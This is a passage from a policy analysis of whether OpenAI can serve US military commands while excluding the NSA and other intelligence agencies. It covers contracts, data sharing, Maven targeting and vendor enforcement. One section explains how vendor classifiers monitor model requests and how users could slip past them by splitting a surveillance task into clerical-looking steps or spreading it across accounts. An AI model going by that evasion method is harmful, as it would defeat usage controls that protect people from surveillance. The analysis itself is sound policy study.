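The section also sets practical conditions. Each organization must have the infrastructure its mission needs. Cyber Command must have working systems to plan and control its operations, adequate tools and weapons, a way to collect intelligence and prepare target networks, facilities for training and rehearsal, and fully operational teams. In December 2019 Congress made the test harder by requiring the command to be able to obtain its own tools and "accesses" (ways into foreign networks). The teams must also have shown that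 they can do their main jobs, such as defending the department's networks and supporting other commands.

A vendor could use these conditions as a checklist, since they cover most of what Cyber Command might otherwise have to borrow from the NSA. The Secretary and the chairman do not appear to have made the certification by December 2026. This may be because Cyber Command still depends too heavily on the NSA, or because successive administrations preferred to keep one leader for both.

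President Obama objected to the conditions when he signed the act, calling them "unnecessary and bureaucratic". His administration had planned a phased separation in which the NSA would keep supporting Cyber Command's operations.

Congress added another obstacle in December 2025. Section 1508 of the FY2026 defense authorization act bars the department from using funds to change the authorities of Cyber Command's commander, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The Record's *Trump signs defense bill allocating millions for Cyber Command* reports that the ban covers spending to "reduce or diminish the responsibilities, authorities, or organizational oversight" of the commander and effectively preserves the dual hat.

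Congress probably intended that, but the quoted words do not mention the NSA. A lawyer could argue that a commander who gave up the NSA would keep every Cyber Command power. A related Senate bill from July 2025 was clearer because it would also have frozen the commander's "command structure", according to Congress.wiki (2025).

### Speed and concentrated power

Suppose an enemy controls its air defenses through a server whose traffic the NSA has been reading for two years. Cyber Command wants to disable the server before an air raid. Doing so would end the NSA's collection and might reveal how the agency got in.

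Supporters of the dual hat, under which one officer leads both Cyber Command and the NSA, argue that a single leader who understands both missions can quickly settle conflicts between them. Two leaders might spend days negotiating or have to take the dispute to the Secretary of Defense. Cyber Command can also use the NSA's access to a target's server, while a fully separate command might have to find its own. In 2022, a review group under Joseph Dunford, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs, favored keeping the arrangement.

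Opponents see the same decision as a conflict of interest. A person who holds both jobs may give up a valuable source too easily under pressure to help with the raid, or may hold the military back to protect the source. Either way, nobody of equal rank can argue the other side to the Secretary.

They also worry about giving one officer so much power over both surveillance and attack. In 2013, after Edward Snowden's leaks, a review group appointed by Obama recommended that different people hold the two posts. By 2019 many people considered a split inevitable, according to *Should Cyber Command and the NSA Have Separate Leadership?* (Di Pane, 2019), but it still has not happened.

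If the dual hat stays, a vendor that supplies only Cyber Command has to rely on the NSA's own director to keep the NSA from using its model. This could help the vendor, because one order from Rudd would bind both staffs. But Rudd told senators in January that his "first priority is speed", and keeping the model from NSA analysts who work on the same campus as the command would slow those analysts down.

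A split would give the vendor a separate customer, whose leader has no duty to equip the NSA. It would not necessarily separate the staff or the tools, since even Obama's plan kept the NSA's support in place. It could also weaken the exclusion. To meet the conditions in Section 1642, Cyber Command needs its own means of collecting intelligence, and a ban on "agencies like the NSA" would cover less intelligence work as the command did more of it for itself.

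### OpenAI's contract with Cyber Command

OpenAI's contract with Cyber Command is the most direct test so far of supplying the command while excluding the NSA. HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HB00012690001* (2025) lists a $3.5 million prototype agreement for "AI platform training". The command's own procurement office awarded it and committed the full amount. The work was to take place in Columbia, Maryland, a few miles from Fort Meade, from October 16, 2025 to October 15, 2026. The agreement has ended unless the command extended it.

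OpenAI's contract with Cyber Command was still in force on March 2, 2026, when the company announced that the NSA would not use its services. The journalist Jack Poulson pointed this out in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* and described the award as OpenAI's largest public payout from the federal government. The Defense Department had committed only about $2 million under the better-known $200 million agreement.

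Few people had noticed the Cyber Command award, partly because agreements of this type do not appear on USASpending.gov, the government's main public spending site. Another federal database listed them, but in late February its website began redirecting visitors to a system that requires an account.

Poulson also found that a security researcher had planted two fake $1 subawards to OpenAI in federal procurement databases to show how easy it was. An entry in these databases therefore does not always prove that a real payment was made. The Cyber Command entry is more credible because it records a direct award and Cyber Command officials created and approved it.

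The phrase "AI platform training" could mean teaching people to use a model or training a model for the command. The record's product code is for information technology training, which suggests that OpenAI taught staff. But the government normally uses a prototype agreement to develop or test something, so the work may have gone beyond classes. It is unclear which OpenAI products the command used, or on which networks.

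The award shows that OpenAI was working for Cyber Command, a military command, while it excluded the NSA, an intelligence agency. It does not show that anyone at the NSA used an OpenAI model, and Poulson does not claim this. It also does not contradict OpenAI's statement, which named the NSA but not Cyber Command.

Poulson also notes that Paul Nakasone, a member of OpenAI's board, previously led both organizations. OpenAI did not respond when Poulson asked whether it had done anything to manage a possible conflict of interest. There is no public evidence that Nakasone influenced the award, which HigherGov lists as competitive. But given his career, OpenAI very likely knew how closely the two organizations work together.

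A more practical problem is that the exclusion may not have been part of Cyber Command's contract. OpenAI announced the exclusion alongside changes to its agreement with the department's AI office, which HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012* lists as a separate award. Changing one contract does not normally change another. Unless Cyber Command's contract had its own term about the NSA, nothing in it would have stopped the command from sending people with NSA duties to OpenAI's training. OpenAI's statement covered "our services" in general, so their attendance might have broken the promise even if the contract allowed it.

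### The NSA's divided access to Mythos 5

For a time, the NSA had the opposite arrangement with Anthropic's Mythos models. It could use them while its parent department was blacklisting Anthropic. A source told Axios that in April 2026 the NSA was one of about 40 organizations with access to the first version, Mythos Preview.

In June, some of the NSA's staff lost access to a newer version, Mythos 5. The Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to keep Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5, from all foreign nationals, "whether inside or outside the United States". Anthropic shut off both models for every customer to make sure it complied, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

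Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* reports that some of the agency's analysts learned on a Friday that they would lose Mythos. The NSA's red teams, which try to break into the government's own systems to find weaknesses, lost it too. A US official told The Economist's defense editor that the red teams had received authority to use the model through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for selected early users. Another person said the NSA might still be able to use earlier versions under previous arrangements.

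The official's explanation seems incomplete. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* reports that some early users in the same program kept Mythos Preview, so being in Glasswing did not by itself mean losing all access. The most likely explanation is that the red teams had moved to Mythos 5, which the order covered. Nextgov/FCW's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reports that the NSA had been using the latest Mythos build.

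The interruption was short. On June 26 the government let about 100 organizations return to Mythos 5, and on June 30 it lifted the remaining controls. The first group included government agencies, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026), but it is unclear when the NSA's analysts and red teams got the model back.

The episode suggests that access can differ within one agency. The NSA could evidently tell at least some Mythos 5 users to stop, while other arrangements may have continued. An agency that can do this could probably also keep a list of staff who are barred from using an OpenAI model.

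But the division followed the model's version and the program that supplied it, not the line between military and intelligence work. The red teams lost access along with the analysts, though they were testing the security of internal networks, a task close to Cyber Command's job of defending the department's systems. Withdrawing one version from everybody is also much easier than letting one person use it while barring a colleague in the same building. Excluding the NSA at Fort Meade would require the harder kind of division, and the agency would have to maintain it for years because of a company's terms, with no government order requiring it.

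### One analyst, two jobs and one account

Suppose a Navy analyst spends Monday to Wednesday on a Cyber Command team and the rest of the week in an NSA office. The team and the office are both studying the computer network of a foreign naval port. Cyber Command has given the analyst an account for an OpenAI model, on terms that exclude the NSA.

On Tuesday the analyst uploads a record of which of the port's 4,000 machines communicate with each other and asks which machines the port depends on most. The model identifies 12, and Cyber Command includes them in a plan for shutting down the port in a war. On Thursday, at the NSA, the analyst realizes that most of the port's network traffic passes through the same 12 machines, which makes them good places to intercept it. The analyst reopens Tuesday's conversation and asks the model which three would reveal the most about ship movements.

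Thursday's question violates the exclusion on almost any reading, because the person asking it is doing NSA work. But the same person asked both questions through the same account, about the same data, and the account holder would appear to be Cyber Command both times.

The first remedy is to tie the account to the job. The analyst could have an account that works only during shifts at Cyber Command, with a saved history that the analyst cannot open from the NSA. Large platforms may not work this way. On GenAI.mil, which serves the whole department, the analyst might keep the same account in both offices.

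The networks would have to be separate as well. If the analyst can reach the model from the NSA's network, the account rule depends on the analyst remembering to log out. Cyber Command could make the model available only on machines that it controls and NSA offices do not have. Where the two staffs share rooms and systems, this might require a second set of terminals.

Even then, the analyst could type Thursday's question into a Cyber Command terminal the following Monday. Catching this would require linking each request to a task order. The exclusion's defenders have a good argument that this is feasible. The law gives the command and the agency different powers, so people who work for both already have to know which authority they are using before they enter a foreign network. Their orders should show whether they are there to prepare an attack or to collect intelligence.

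Asking a model about data the government already holds is different because the analyst does not enter anyone's network. A single standing order to "study the port" might cover both questions. Cyber Command would have to write narrower orders for using the model than it may need for the analysis itself, and decide in advance how to handle tasks that serve both organizations.

The logs would then have to record the analyst's name and role, the network, the order and the time. Someone outside Rudd's control should be able to read them. Section 167b gives Cyber Command an inspector general who audits its purchasing and contracting, but this official is on the commander's staff. The President appoints the NSA's inspector general, but that office oversees the NSA rather than the command's contracts. The Defense Department's inspector general would be the better choice because that office could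 examine both organizations.

A simpler rule would give accounts only to Cyber Command staff who have no NSA duties. A supervisor could check this against a staff list, without reading anyone's questions. But the rule would shut out the analyst who knows the port's network best, and it might leave units such as Fleet Cyber Command with few people who qualify.

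## Whether intelligence data and requests stay on one side of the line

Even if the Defense Department kept every NSA employee, including the Navy analyst with two jobs, from logging in to an OpenAI model, the agency's intercepts and questions could still reach the model through military colleagues who are allowed to use it. Intelligence agencies collect information mainly to pass it on, and inside the department the recipient is often a military commander.

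### Data, requests and results

Imagine that the NSA has intercepted 5,000 messages about a foreign missile unit, and that Central Command may use a model that the NSA may not. Work could cross between them in three ways:

- The NSA sends the messages to Central Command, whose staff summarize them with the model to plan a strike. Intelligence data has reached a permitted user.
- An NSA analyst has no time to read the messages and asks a colleague at Central Command to run them through the model. A permitted user is doing the excluded agency's work.
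- Central Command summarizes the messages for its own plan and posts the summary where NSA analysts can read it. The model's output has gone back to the excluded agency.

Poulson quotes OpenAI as promising that its services "will not be used by" the department's intelligence agencies. Read literally, the promise doesn't rule out any of the three examples, because the user in each works for Central Command.

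The NSA analyst's request comes closest to a breach. When Altman announced the promise, he added that "any services to those agencies" would require a change to the contract, The Intercept reported. Central Command would be running the NSA's messages, but doing so at the NSA's request looks like a service to the NSA. Courts also tend to avoid reading a contract term in a way that leaves it with no effect, which would happen here if an analyst could get around the term by emailing a request.

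A few more words would settle the point:

| What happens | Ban on use "by" the NSA | Ban on use "by or on behalf of" the NSA |
|---|---|---|
| Central Command runs NSA data for its own plan | Allowed | Allowed |
| Central Command runs NSA data because the NSA asked | Allowed on a literal reading | Forbidden |
| The NSA reads a summary that Central Command made for itself | Allowed | Allowed |

A vendor could go further and bar the model from reading intelligence data at all. Central Command would then have a planning tool that could not read most of what the command knows about the enemy.

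### What the sharing rules require

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 5240.01* (2024) gives defense intelligence components "an affirmative responsibility to share" the data they hold and the "resulting analysis" with one another, the rest of the intelligence community and other relevant federal departments. They must still protect sources and methods and obey legal limits. The directive also describes defense intelligence as something the department provides to "warfighters for military planning and operations", so the NSA's messages would routinely reach Central Command.

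The duty to share also applies to results going back to the NSA. Central Command's intelligence staff counts as a defense intelligence component when it does intelligence work, so a summary it produced with a model would be "resulting analysis". The staff would normally be expected to share it with the NSA. A vendor that wanted to prevent this would be asking the department to make an exception to its own policy.

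A joint task force is a temporary headquarters that draws people from several services and agencies, who may sit next to each other. An NSA representative there can look up a report on the agency's system and hand it to a planner who has an account with the model. The agency's reports will probably reach the model even if the representative never uses it.

The department's 2016 manual on intelligence activities has rules for "shared repositories", databases that more than one organization uses. Each participant must follow the rules that apply to its own work and tell the host about any limits on the information about Americans that it contributes. Letting other participants see that information counts as passing it on, which needs its own justification. But these rules mainly protect Americans and have little effect on who reads messages between foreign missile crews, which depends more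 on security classification and the need to know.

Tighter rules apply to raw signals intelligence, meaning intercepts that nobody has yet evaluated or stripped of Americans' details. In January 2017 the government completed procedures that let the NSA share raw intercepts collected under Executive Order 12333 with other members of the intelligence community. A member must explain why it needs them for its foreign intelligence or counterintelligence mission, sign an agreement with the NSA, train its analysts and audit their searches. The procedures do not cover intercepts collected under FISA.

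Central Command is not a member of the intelligence community, so it could not request raw intercepts in its own name. Its staff would mostly work from finished NSA reports, although some military units handle raw intercepts under the NSA's authority. This favors excluding the agencies, because a model that only the commands could use would mostly process what the NSA had chosen to report, and rarely the bulk intercepts that worried OpenAI's critics. However, Army Intelligence is a member, and a ban on "agencies like the NSA" may not cover it. If the ban does not, Army Intelligence could request raw intercepts and run them through the model.

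### Maven and the NGA

The Maven Smart System, a targeting and planning platform supplied by the data analysis company Palantir, already serves both intelligence and military work. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Defense Department launched in 2017 to use software to identify people and objects in surveillance footage.

Around 2022 the department began dividing the project between the NGA, which analyzes imagery, and its own AI office, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). The NGA's share, NGA Maven, became a program of record (a permanent program with its own budget line) in November 2023, as Defense Daily's *Project Maven Transitions to Program of Record* reported. Palantir said in 2024 that the NGA's program provided the cloud infrastructure, software and AI for the AI office's project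 to connect the military's sensors and commanders. An intelligence agency was therefore running part of the system that commanders used to find targets.

A March 9, 2026 memo from Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg moves the Maven Smart System's administration, oversight and support from the NGA to the AI office, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). The research and engineering directorate takes over as authorizing official, which means it decides whether the system is secure enough to run on the department's networks. The Army handles the contracts. Feinberg wanted the transition finished by the end of September.

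It is unclear whether the department met that deadline. In August the AI office had a new Maven director, Colonel Molly Solsbury, who once commanded a military intelligence brigade. But an official told DefenseScoop that the department was still evaluating "programmatic options". According to Newsroom America, the department renamed the AI office the Super Intelligence Office in November.

The transfer should help a vendor that excludes the NGA. Before it, NGA staff might have had to install or repair the vendor's model inside Maven, and someone would have had to decide whether that counted as using it. But the transfer does not appear to change where Maven's data comes from. Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book about Project Maven, told DefenseScoop that, as she read the memo, nothing would in theory change for the NGA's own program.

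In simplified form, a target might pass through these steps:

1. The NGA examines a satellite image and identifies a building.
2. The DIA records what the building is for in a military database.
3. Central Command's staff use that record to work out coordinates and add the building to a target list.
4. Maven displays the target alongside other data and recommends a weapon, and an officer decides whether to strike.
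5. Intelligence analysts study new images to assess the damage, and someone updates the record.

A language model could help at every step. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that Anthropic's Claude was part of Maven during the Iran campaign and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Anthropic allowed intelligence analysis, so nobody had to ask which agency had supplied the data. If Anthropic had instead excluded the DIA and the NGA by name, Central Command could still have used Claude in the same way on the same data.

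By September 2026 every combatant command was using Maven to analyze both intelligence and operations data, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said the department was also adding supply, budget and readiness data. As Maven combines more of these sources, it becomes harder to give military planners a model that never reads intelligence. For example, a request about ammunition stocks could draw on an intelligence estimate of how many targets remain.

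### Outdated target data at Minab

The military reportedly used one such record in a strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on February 28, the first day of the war. The strike killed more than a hundred people, most of them children. Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated information that the DIA provided, according to people briefed on the investigation's preliminary findings. Their account to CNN appears in KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. The school had once shared a compound with a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, but satellite images from 2016 showed a fence between them and a separate entrance.

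Investigators were also examining the NGA's work, according to New York Times reporting summarized in NDTV's *US Missile Struck Iran School Due To 'Targeting Error' Using Outdated Data*. An analyst had noticed the changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that the tool was not linked to the official target database.

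US officials told American media that some of Central Command's staff had expected Maven to flag outdated information, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026). Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data. Former military leaders said in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that reviewers would normally have checked the target in the day or two before the attack, giving people another chance to catch the error.

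In July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the findings of its probe into the Iran school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had not published them by late November 2026, so the account may change.

If the reports are right, the DIA's old record reached Central Command through normal channels while the correction stayed in another system. The barrier between the systems seems to have existed because nobody had connected two pieces of software, rather than because of legal authority, so it offers little support for agency exclusions. The department now has a strong reason to connect its databases more closely, which could prevent another such mistake but would also give more intelligence data to the military users whom OpenAI is willing to supply.

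### Purchased data on both sides

Commercially available information can reach both sides of the line without anyone in the government sharing it, because a data broker can sell the same file to an intelligence agency and a combatant command.

The DIA's purchases of phone location data are the best documented. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government generally needs a warrant to get a person's location records from a phone company. In a memo that became public in 2021, the DIA said it "does not construe the Carpenter decision to require a judicial warrant" for data it buys, according to Understanding AI's *The Pentagon’s bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained*. No independent court has ruled on the argument, and Laperruque notes that the executive branch has never published its full legal reasoning.

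When asked whether the department might use OpenAI's models to analyze commercial data at scale, the company's Katrina Mulligan replied that "the Pentagon has no legal authority to do this." The DIA's memo contradicts this, at least on a literal reading. So does Senator Ron Wyden, who has investigated the purchases for years and told The Intercept that the Pentagon had bought and analyzed "vast amounts" of Americans' location and browsing data. Within days, OpenAI added a reference to purchased data to its agreement, which would have served little purpose if the department could not use such data.

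Special Operations Command has also bought location data. Laperruque's figure of nearly a million Americans in the prayer app's data (980,000) is based on the assumption that Americans make up 1 percent of the app's 98 million users. If the share were only 0.1 percent, the data would still include 98,000 Americans.

The example has two other weaknesses. The figure of 98 million, reported by Motherboard, the news site that broke the story in 2020, counts downloads, and many people download an app more than once or delete it. Motherboard also traced the app's data to the military through a different broker from the one it said had supplied Special Operations Command, so the command may never have held that data. It did buy access to phone location data from other apps, so the broader point still holds.

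The NSA has bought data about internet connections, including some that began and ended inside the United States. Paul Nakasone, who was then the agency's director and later joined OpenAI's board, confirmed this in a letter that Wyden released in January 2024. Such data typically records which computers communicated and when, but not the content. Even so, a connection to the website of a suicide hotline or an addiction clinic can reveal a lot about the person who made it. Nakasone also wrote that the NSA did not buy location data from phones known to be in the United States.

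On these accounts, the NSA, which OpenAI named in its exclusion, had not bought Americans' phone location data, while a combatant command that OpenAI may supply had bought data from the wider location market. A ban on the NSA would keep the model away from the agency's own internet records but would not stop a command from buying similar records and analyzing them with the model. To prevent that, OpenAI would have to rely on its separate clause about domestic surveillance, in which the meaning of "surveillance" is uncertain.

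The rules for buying data also differ. In a 2024 framework, the Director of National Intelligence told intelligence agencies to document and protect the most sensitive data they buy. The framework applies to members of the intelligence community, so it does not directly bind Special Operations Command. Excluding intelligence agencies could therefore leave the model available to data buyers who face fewer rules.

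### Work on another agency's behalf

Laperruque asks whether anything would prevent an intelligence agency from having another part of the Department of Defense run tasks for it. Under a related rule in the department's directive, an intelligence component may not ask anyone else to carry out intelligence activities that break the department's procedures. For example, the NSA cannot avoid its limits on collecting Americans' calls by getting an Army office to collect them. But a vendor's terms are not part of those procedures, so if the Army office can lawfully analyze some messages with its model, the directive does not stop the NSA from asking it to.

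Under the directive, the NSA's director, as the head of a defense intelligence component, could formally authorize a military office with an OpenAI account to analyze the agency's intercepts. If the office belonged to Cyber Command, the director, General Rudd, would be authorizing a command he also leads.

Formal arrangements at least leave records. Parts of the department often help each other under written support agreements, and sometimes pay each other under the Economy Act, which covers purchases between government offices. A contract could require Central Command to record who requested each task and to refuse requests from excluded agencies. Informal favors between analysts would be much harder to detect.

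Some requests would also be hard to classify. Suppose Central Command asks the NSA who leads the missile unit. An NSA analyst replies that the answer is probably in the 5,000 messages and suggests running them through Central Command's model. The command does so and sends back a name, which the analyst includes in a report for the White House. Central Command wanted the answer, but the NSA suggested the task and used the result.

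A ban on use "by or on behalf of" the NSA should probably allow this, because Central Command needed the name for its own work. A practical test is whether the command would have wanted the task done even if the agency had not asked. If the messages were about a trade negotiation on another continent, the command almost certainly would not have wanted it done.

There is no public evidence that the NSA has asked a military user to run an OpenAI model for it. The agency has plenty of material to analyze, and DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*, reported in September that the agency expected AI to speed up tasks that take days or weeks. But the NSA has had access to Anthropic's models, and analysts who already have a good model have little reason to send intercepts to another office. They would have more reason to do so if OpenAI's model were much better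 at something the agency needed, such as translating a rare dialect.

### How well existing controls separate data

Defenders of an exclusion can reply that the government already separates data by purpose, even inside shared systems. Under the 2016 manual, intelligence components may give access to information about Americans only to staff with the right clearance and a mission that requires it. Searches must be relevant to an authorized purpose, and components must periodically audit them. If software can keep an analyst out of a file on those grounds, it could presumably also enforce a vendor's terms.

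The DIA's handling of phone location data is an example of such separation. The agency told Wyden that its supplier did not distinguish American phones from foreign ones, so it moved the American records into a separate database. Staff needed approval from lawyers, compliance officials and senior leaders to search that database, and had received it five times in two and a half years. These are the agency's own figures, but they suggest that an intelligence agency can restrict access to sensitive data when it chooses to.

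The FBI's searches of messages collected under Section 702 of FISA suggest that small software changes can have a large effect. In 2021 the bureau changed its search system to include those messages only if staff chose to, rather than by default. The FBI reported up to 3.4 million searches for Americans' information in the year to November 2021 and about 204,000 in the following year. The change does not explain the whole drop, since about 1.9 million of the earlier searches came from an investigation into one hacking campaign.

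The NSA's record is more mixed. An internal audit leaked by Edward Snowden counted 2,776 violations of privacy rules or court orders in the year to March 2012. Many were accidents, such as continuing to intercept a foreigner's phone after that person traveled to the United States. Understanding AI reports that a few NSA employees deliberately spied on romantic interests, which the agency called "very rare".

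In 2016, the NSA reported a more relevant failure to the surveillance court. Its analysts had repeatedly used Americans' names or other identifiers to search a category of intercepts where the rules had banned such searches since 2011. The agency blamed human error and the design of its systems. It had trained analysts and auditors, but its tools still let people run the banned searches.

These cases suggest that separation works better when the software blocks a forbidden search or makes the user request it than when analysts have to remember a rule. Audits find violations, though sometimes years later.

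A further difficulty for vendors is that the existing controls track whether a file contains information about Americans, how secret it is and whether a user has a reason to see it. They were not designed to record that Central Command ran a task at the NSA's request, or to block the NSA from reading a summary because OpenAI's model wrote it.

The department could add such labels. Intelligence agencies already mark some reports "originator controlled", so other offices need the originating agency's permission to pass them on. Central Command could put a similar mark on everything its model produced and keep it from the NSA. But if one of those summaries indicated that the missile unit was about to fire, even OpenAI would presumably want the NSA to see it. It would make more sense to share results freely and restrict who can order the work, which would require a reliable record of who requested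 each task.

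## Whether a vendor can detect and stop excluded use

A record of who requested each task would sit on the Defense Department's own networks. To enforce an exclusion, a vendor would have to see that record or trust the department to act on it. OpenAI says it does not rely on trust alone. According to its account of the February agreement, the company supplies the model only through the cloud, runs classifiers on the model's use, keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, and has its own security-cleared staff "in the loop". OpenAI's Katrina Mulligan argued that how the company deploys the model matters more than the contract's clauses, according to DigitalToday.

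OpenAI presents these safeguards as a way to "independently verify" its red lines on mass domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. Keeping out the NSA is not one of those red lines, and enforcing it requires different information. A vendor needs to know whom the user works for to enforce a ban on named agencies, the user's legal authority to enforce a ban on Title 50 work, and what the user is trying to do to enforce an activity limit.

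### What OpenAI's safeguards can reveal

In a cloud-only deployment, the model stays in a data center and users send it requests over a network. OpenAI emphasizes that this keeps the model off drones and other devices where it might control a weapon. It also lets the company count requests and shut off accounts, which it couldn't do if it handed over a copy of the model.

A cloud service normally records which account sent each request. If every account belongs to a known organization, the vendor can tell whether a request came from the NSA or Central Command without reading it. But the Department of War may put its own platform, such as GenAI.mil, between the user and the vendor. More than 1.3 million people used GenAI.mil in its first five months, according to the department. If the platform forwards all their requests through one connection, OpenAI may learn only that a request came from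 GenAI.mil. Neither OpenAI nor the department has published what identifying details the platform passes on.

The department could label each request with the user's employer. This would identify a civilian on the NSA's payroll, but a sailor assigned to the agency might appear as a member of the Navy. The vendor would not know the user's legal authority or purpose unless someone added them to the label.

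Classifiers could supply some of the information missing from the account. A classifier is a program, often a small AI model, that sorts requests or answers into categories such as "weapons" or "personal data". A vendor could train one to spot the headings and markings on NSA reports. However, Central Command's staff are supposed to read NSA reports, so the markings would show where the data came from but not who was asking about it.

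A classifier's errors would also be a problem. The department counted "tens of millions" of prompts on GenAI.mil over those five months. Thirty million would be about 200,000 a day. If 200 of each day's prompts came from excluded users, a classifier that caught 90 percent of them and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the rest would flag 180 forbidden prompts and about 2,000 permitted ones. On a classified network, someone with the right clearance would have to read all the flagged prompts to find the 180. Even a 1 percent false-positive rate seems optimistic, since an NSA analyst and a Central Command analyst might ask the same question about the same report.

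Classifiers are more useful for enforcing limits on activities. A request to list everyone who attended a demonstration looks different from a request to identify a radar. A user can obscure the difference by splitting the work into steps that each look clerical, such as extracting names from one file, matching them to addresses in another and sorting the result by neighborhood. A classifier that examined whole conversations would be more likely to detect this, but the user could spread the steps over several accounts.

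Control of the safety stack determines what OpenAI can do with this information. The company could refuse any account not on a list of permitted organizations, or block a whole category of request. It would learn nothing new about the user by doing so, and the department might object. Tillipman asks which provision would prevail if the safety stack blocked something the "any lawful use" standard allowed. An NSA analyst's request would usually be lawful, so unless the exclusion is a binding term, the department could argue that OpenAI broke the contract by refusing it.

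The department's other dealings with OpenAI suggest that it may resist a vendor's attempts to block excluded use. Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* reports that the "all lawful uses" condition for GenAI.mil meant the company could not impose restrictions for either moral or technical reasons. Altman told employees in March that he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them", according to Tillipman. His remark implies that keeping the safety stack in place depends partly on the department's willingness to tolerate it.

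The contract paper that called for models with "minimal refusal rates" supports the same conclusion. But OpenAI says it rejected the phrase, and a department spokesman told The Intercept that the phrase appears in no active contract with the company. If a model almost never refused, OpenAI could still run classifiers around it to detect forbidden requests, but would need some way other than the model's refusals to block them.

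OpenAI's cleared engineers are the people most likely to learn a user's purpose and authority. An engineer who helps a Central Command team set up the model will probably hear what the team wants it for and who gave the order, and might notice that someone working nearby is from the DIA. The released contract lets OpenAI's engineers work at combatant commands, so some could learn this information there.

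A vendor's engineers could watch only a small part of the Defense Department, which has more than 2 million service members and nearly 800,000 civilian employees. Their main job is to help people use the model, and the department decides which rooms they can enter. An engineer who saw a forbidden use might be unable to describe it to colleagues who lack clearances, including some of the executives who would have to act on it. A former Pentagon official told The Intercept that the Secretary might reassign even a one-star general for reporting abuse. A contractor's engineer would have less protection, because the government can withdraw the clearance the job requires.

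The contract's "System Oversight" section, which is fully redacted, might answer some of these questions. It could give OpenAI the right to inspect logs, or it could describe how the department supervises the system. The Google and xAI papers have no such section, but this means little so far because the government had not yet released those companies' agreements for classified networks when The Intercept described the papers.

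An agency's exclusion would be fairly easy to check if the department cooperated. The department would give OpenAI a list of permitted organizations, and its network would attach an organization code and a task order number to every request. OpenAI's software would reject any request without a valid code. A cleared auditor would then compare a random sample of requests with their task orders. If the auditor found no violations in 300 requests, excluded use would very probably be below 1 percent of the total. But 1 percent of 200,000 daily requests is 2,000, so the audit could show that the NSA was not a major user without ruling out use by a small team. The department would also issue the codes, so it could give a Cyber Command code to anyone it liked.

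### What OpenAI could do about a breach

If OpenAI caught the NSA using its model, it might want to end the contract. Federal contracts generally don't let a vendor do that when the government violates the terms, although OpenAI says it could, "as with any contract".

An ordinary procurement contract follows the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main purchasing rules. The government can end such a contract for its own convenience, but the company usually has no matching right. Tillipman explains that in a dispute, the company must normally keep working and submit a claim under the Contract Disputes Act. A contracting officer in the department that signed the contract decides the claim first, and the company can then appeal to a board of contract appeals or the Court of Federal Claims.

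The rule is meant to keep the military from losing fuel or ammunition whenever a supplier has a grievance. It has narrow exceptions for serious breaches, such as a long failure to pay. A company that stops work and turns out to be wrong may have to pay for a replacement supplier, so most suppliers would hesitate to stop over a disputed login.

Winning a claim might not help OpenAI much either, because a tribunal would normally award money rather than order the NSA to stop using the model. OpenAI's loss would be hard to put into dollars, though the tribunal might award what the NSA would have paid for the same access.

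An other transaction agreement has fewer fixed rules. According to Tillipman, the Federal Acquisition Regulation generally does not apply, and the Defense Department's guide confirms that the Contract Disputes Act does not either. The two sides can adopt similar procedures or write their own. In March Tillipman could not tell which type of agreement OpenAI had signed, because the company had not said. The papers released in September suggest it was an other transaction, since the February 27 document amends the 2025 prototype agreement.

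OpenAI was therefore free to negotiate the right to terminate the contract, suspend one group of users or send a dispute to an independent referee. It may have obtained all three or none. The published clauses include no terms on disputes or termination, so the company's statement that it could end the contract is plausible but impossible to check.

Termination is also a crude response to one excluded user. OpenAI would have to take the model away from every command and office under the agreement because a few people at the NSA had used it, and the agency would already have its answers. Even then, the department might refuse to give up the model. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders depended so heavily on Claude that the administration would use "government powers" to keep it if Anthropic told the military to stop. A right to suspend individual accounts would be more useful,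 because OpenAI could exercise it without disrupting a war.

Secrecy makes a dispute harder to resolve. Most of the evidence that an NSA team had used the model would be in logs, task orders and staff lists on classified systems. The executive branch decides who may see them, and courts rarely overrule it on security clearances. OpenAI lawyers with clearances might examine some of the records, and a judge can review documents in private. But the head of a department can invoke the state secrets privilege, under which a court excludes evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security.

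In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), the Supreme Court considered what happens to a contract when courts can't resolve a dispute over it without exposing state secrets. The Navy had canceled a stealth aircraft, the A-12, in 1991 because the contractors were late. They replied that the government had caused the delay by withholding what it knew about stealth technology. Each side wanted more than $1 billion from the other. Examining the contractors' defense would have exposed secrets, so the Court left both sides where they had stood when the lawsuit began. The contractors kept what the Navy had already paid them and got nothing more.

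A dispute about NSA use could end the same way, with the agency keeping what it had learned from the model and OpenAI keeping its fees. A vendor therefore has a reason to block forbidden accounts itself, since a court may be unable to do it later. It also has a reason to name a referee with a security clearance in the contract, such as the Defense Department's inspector general.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

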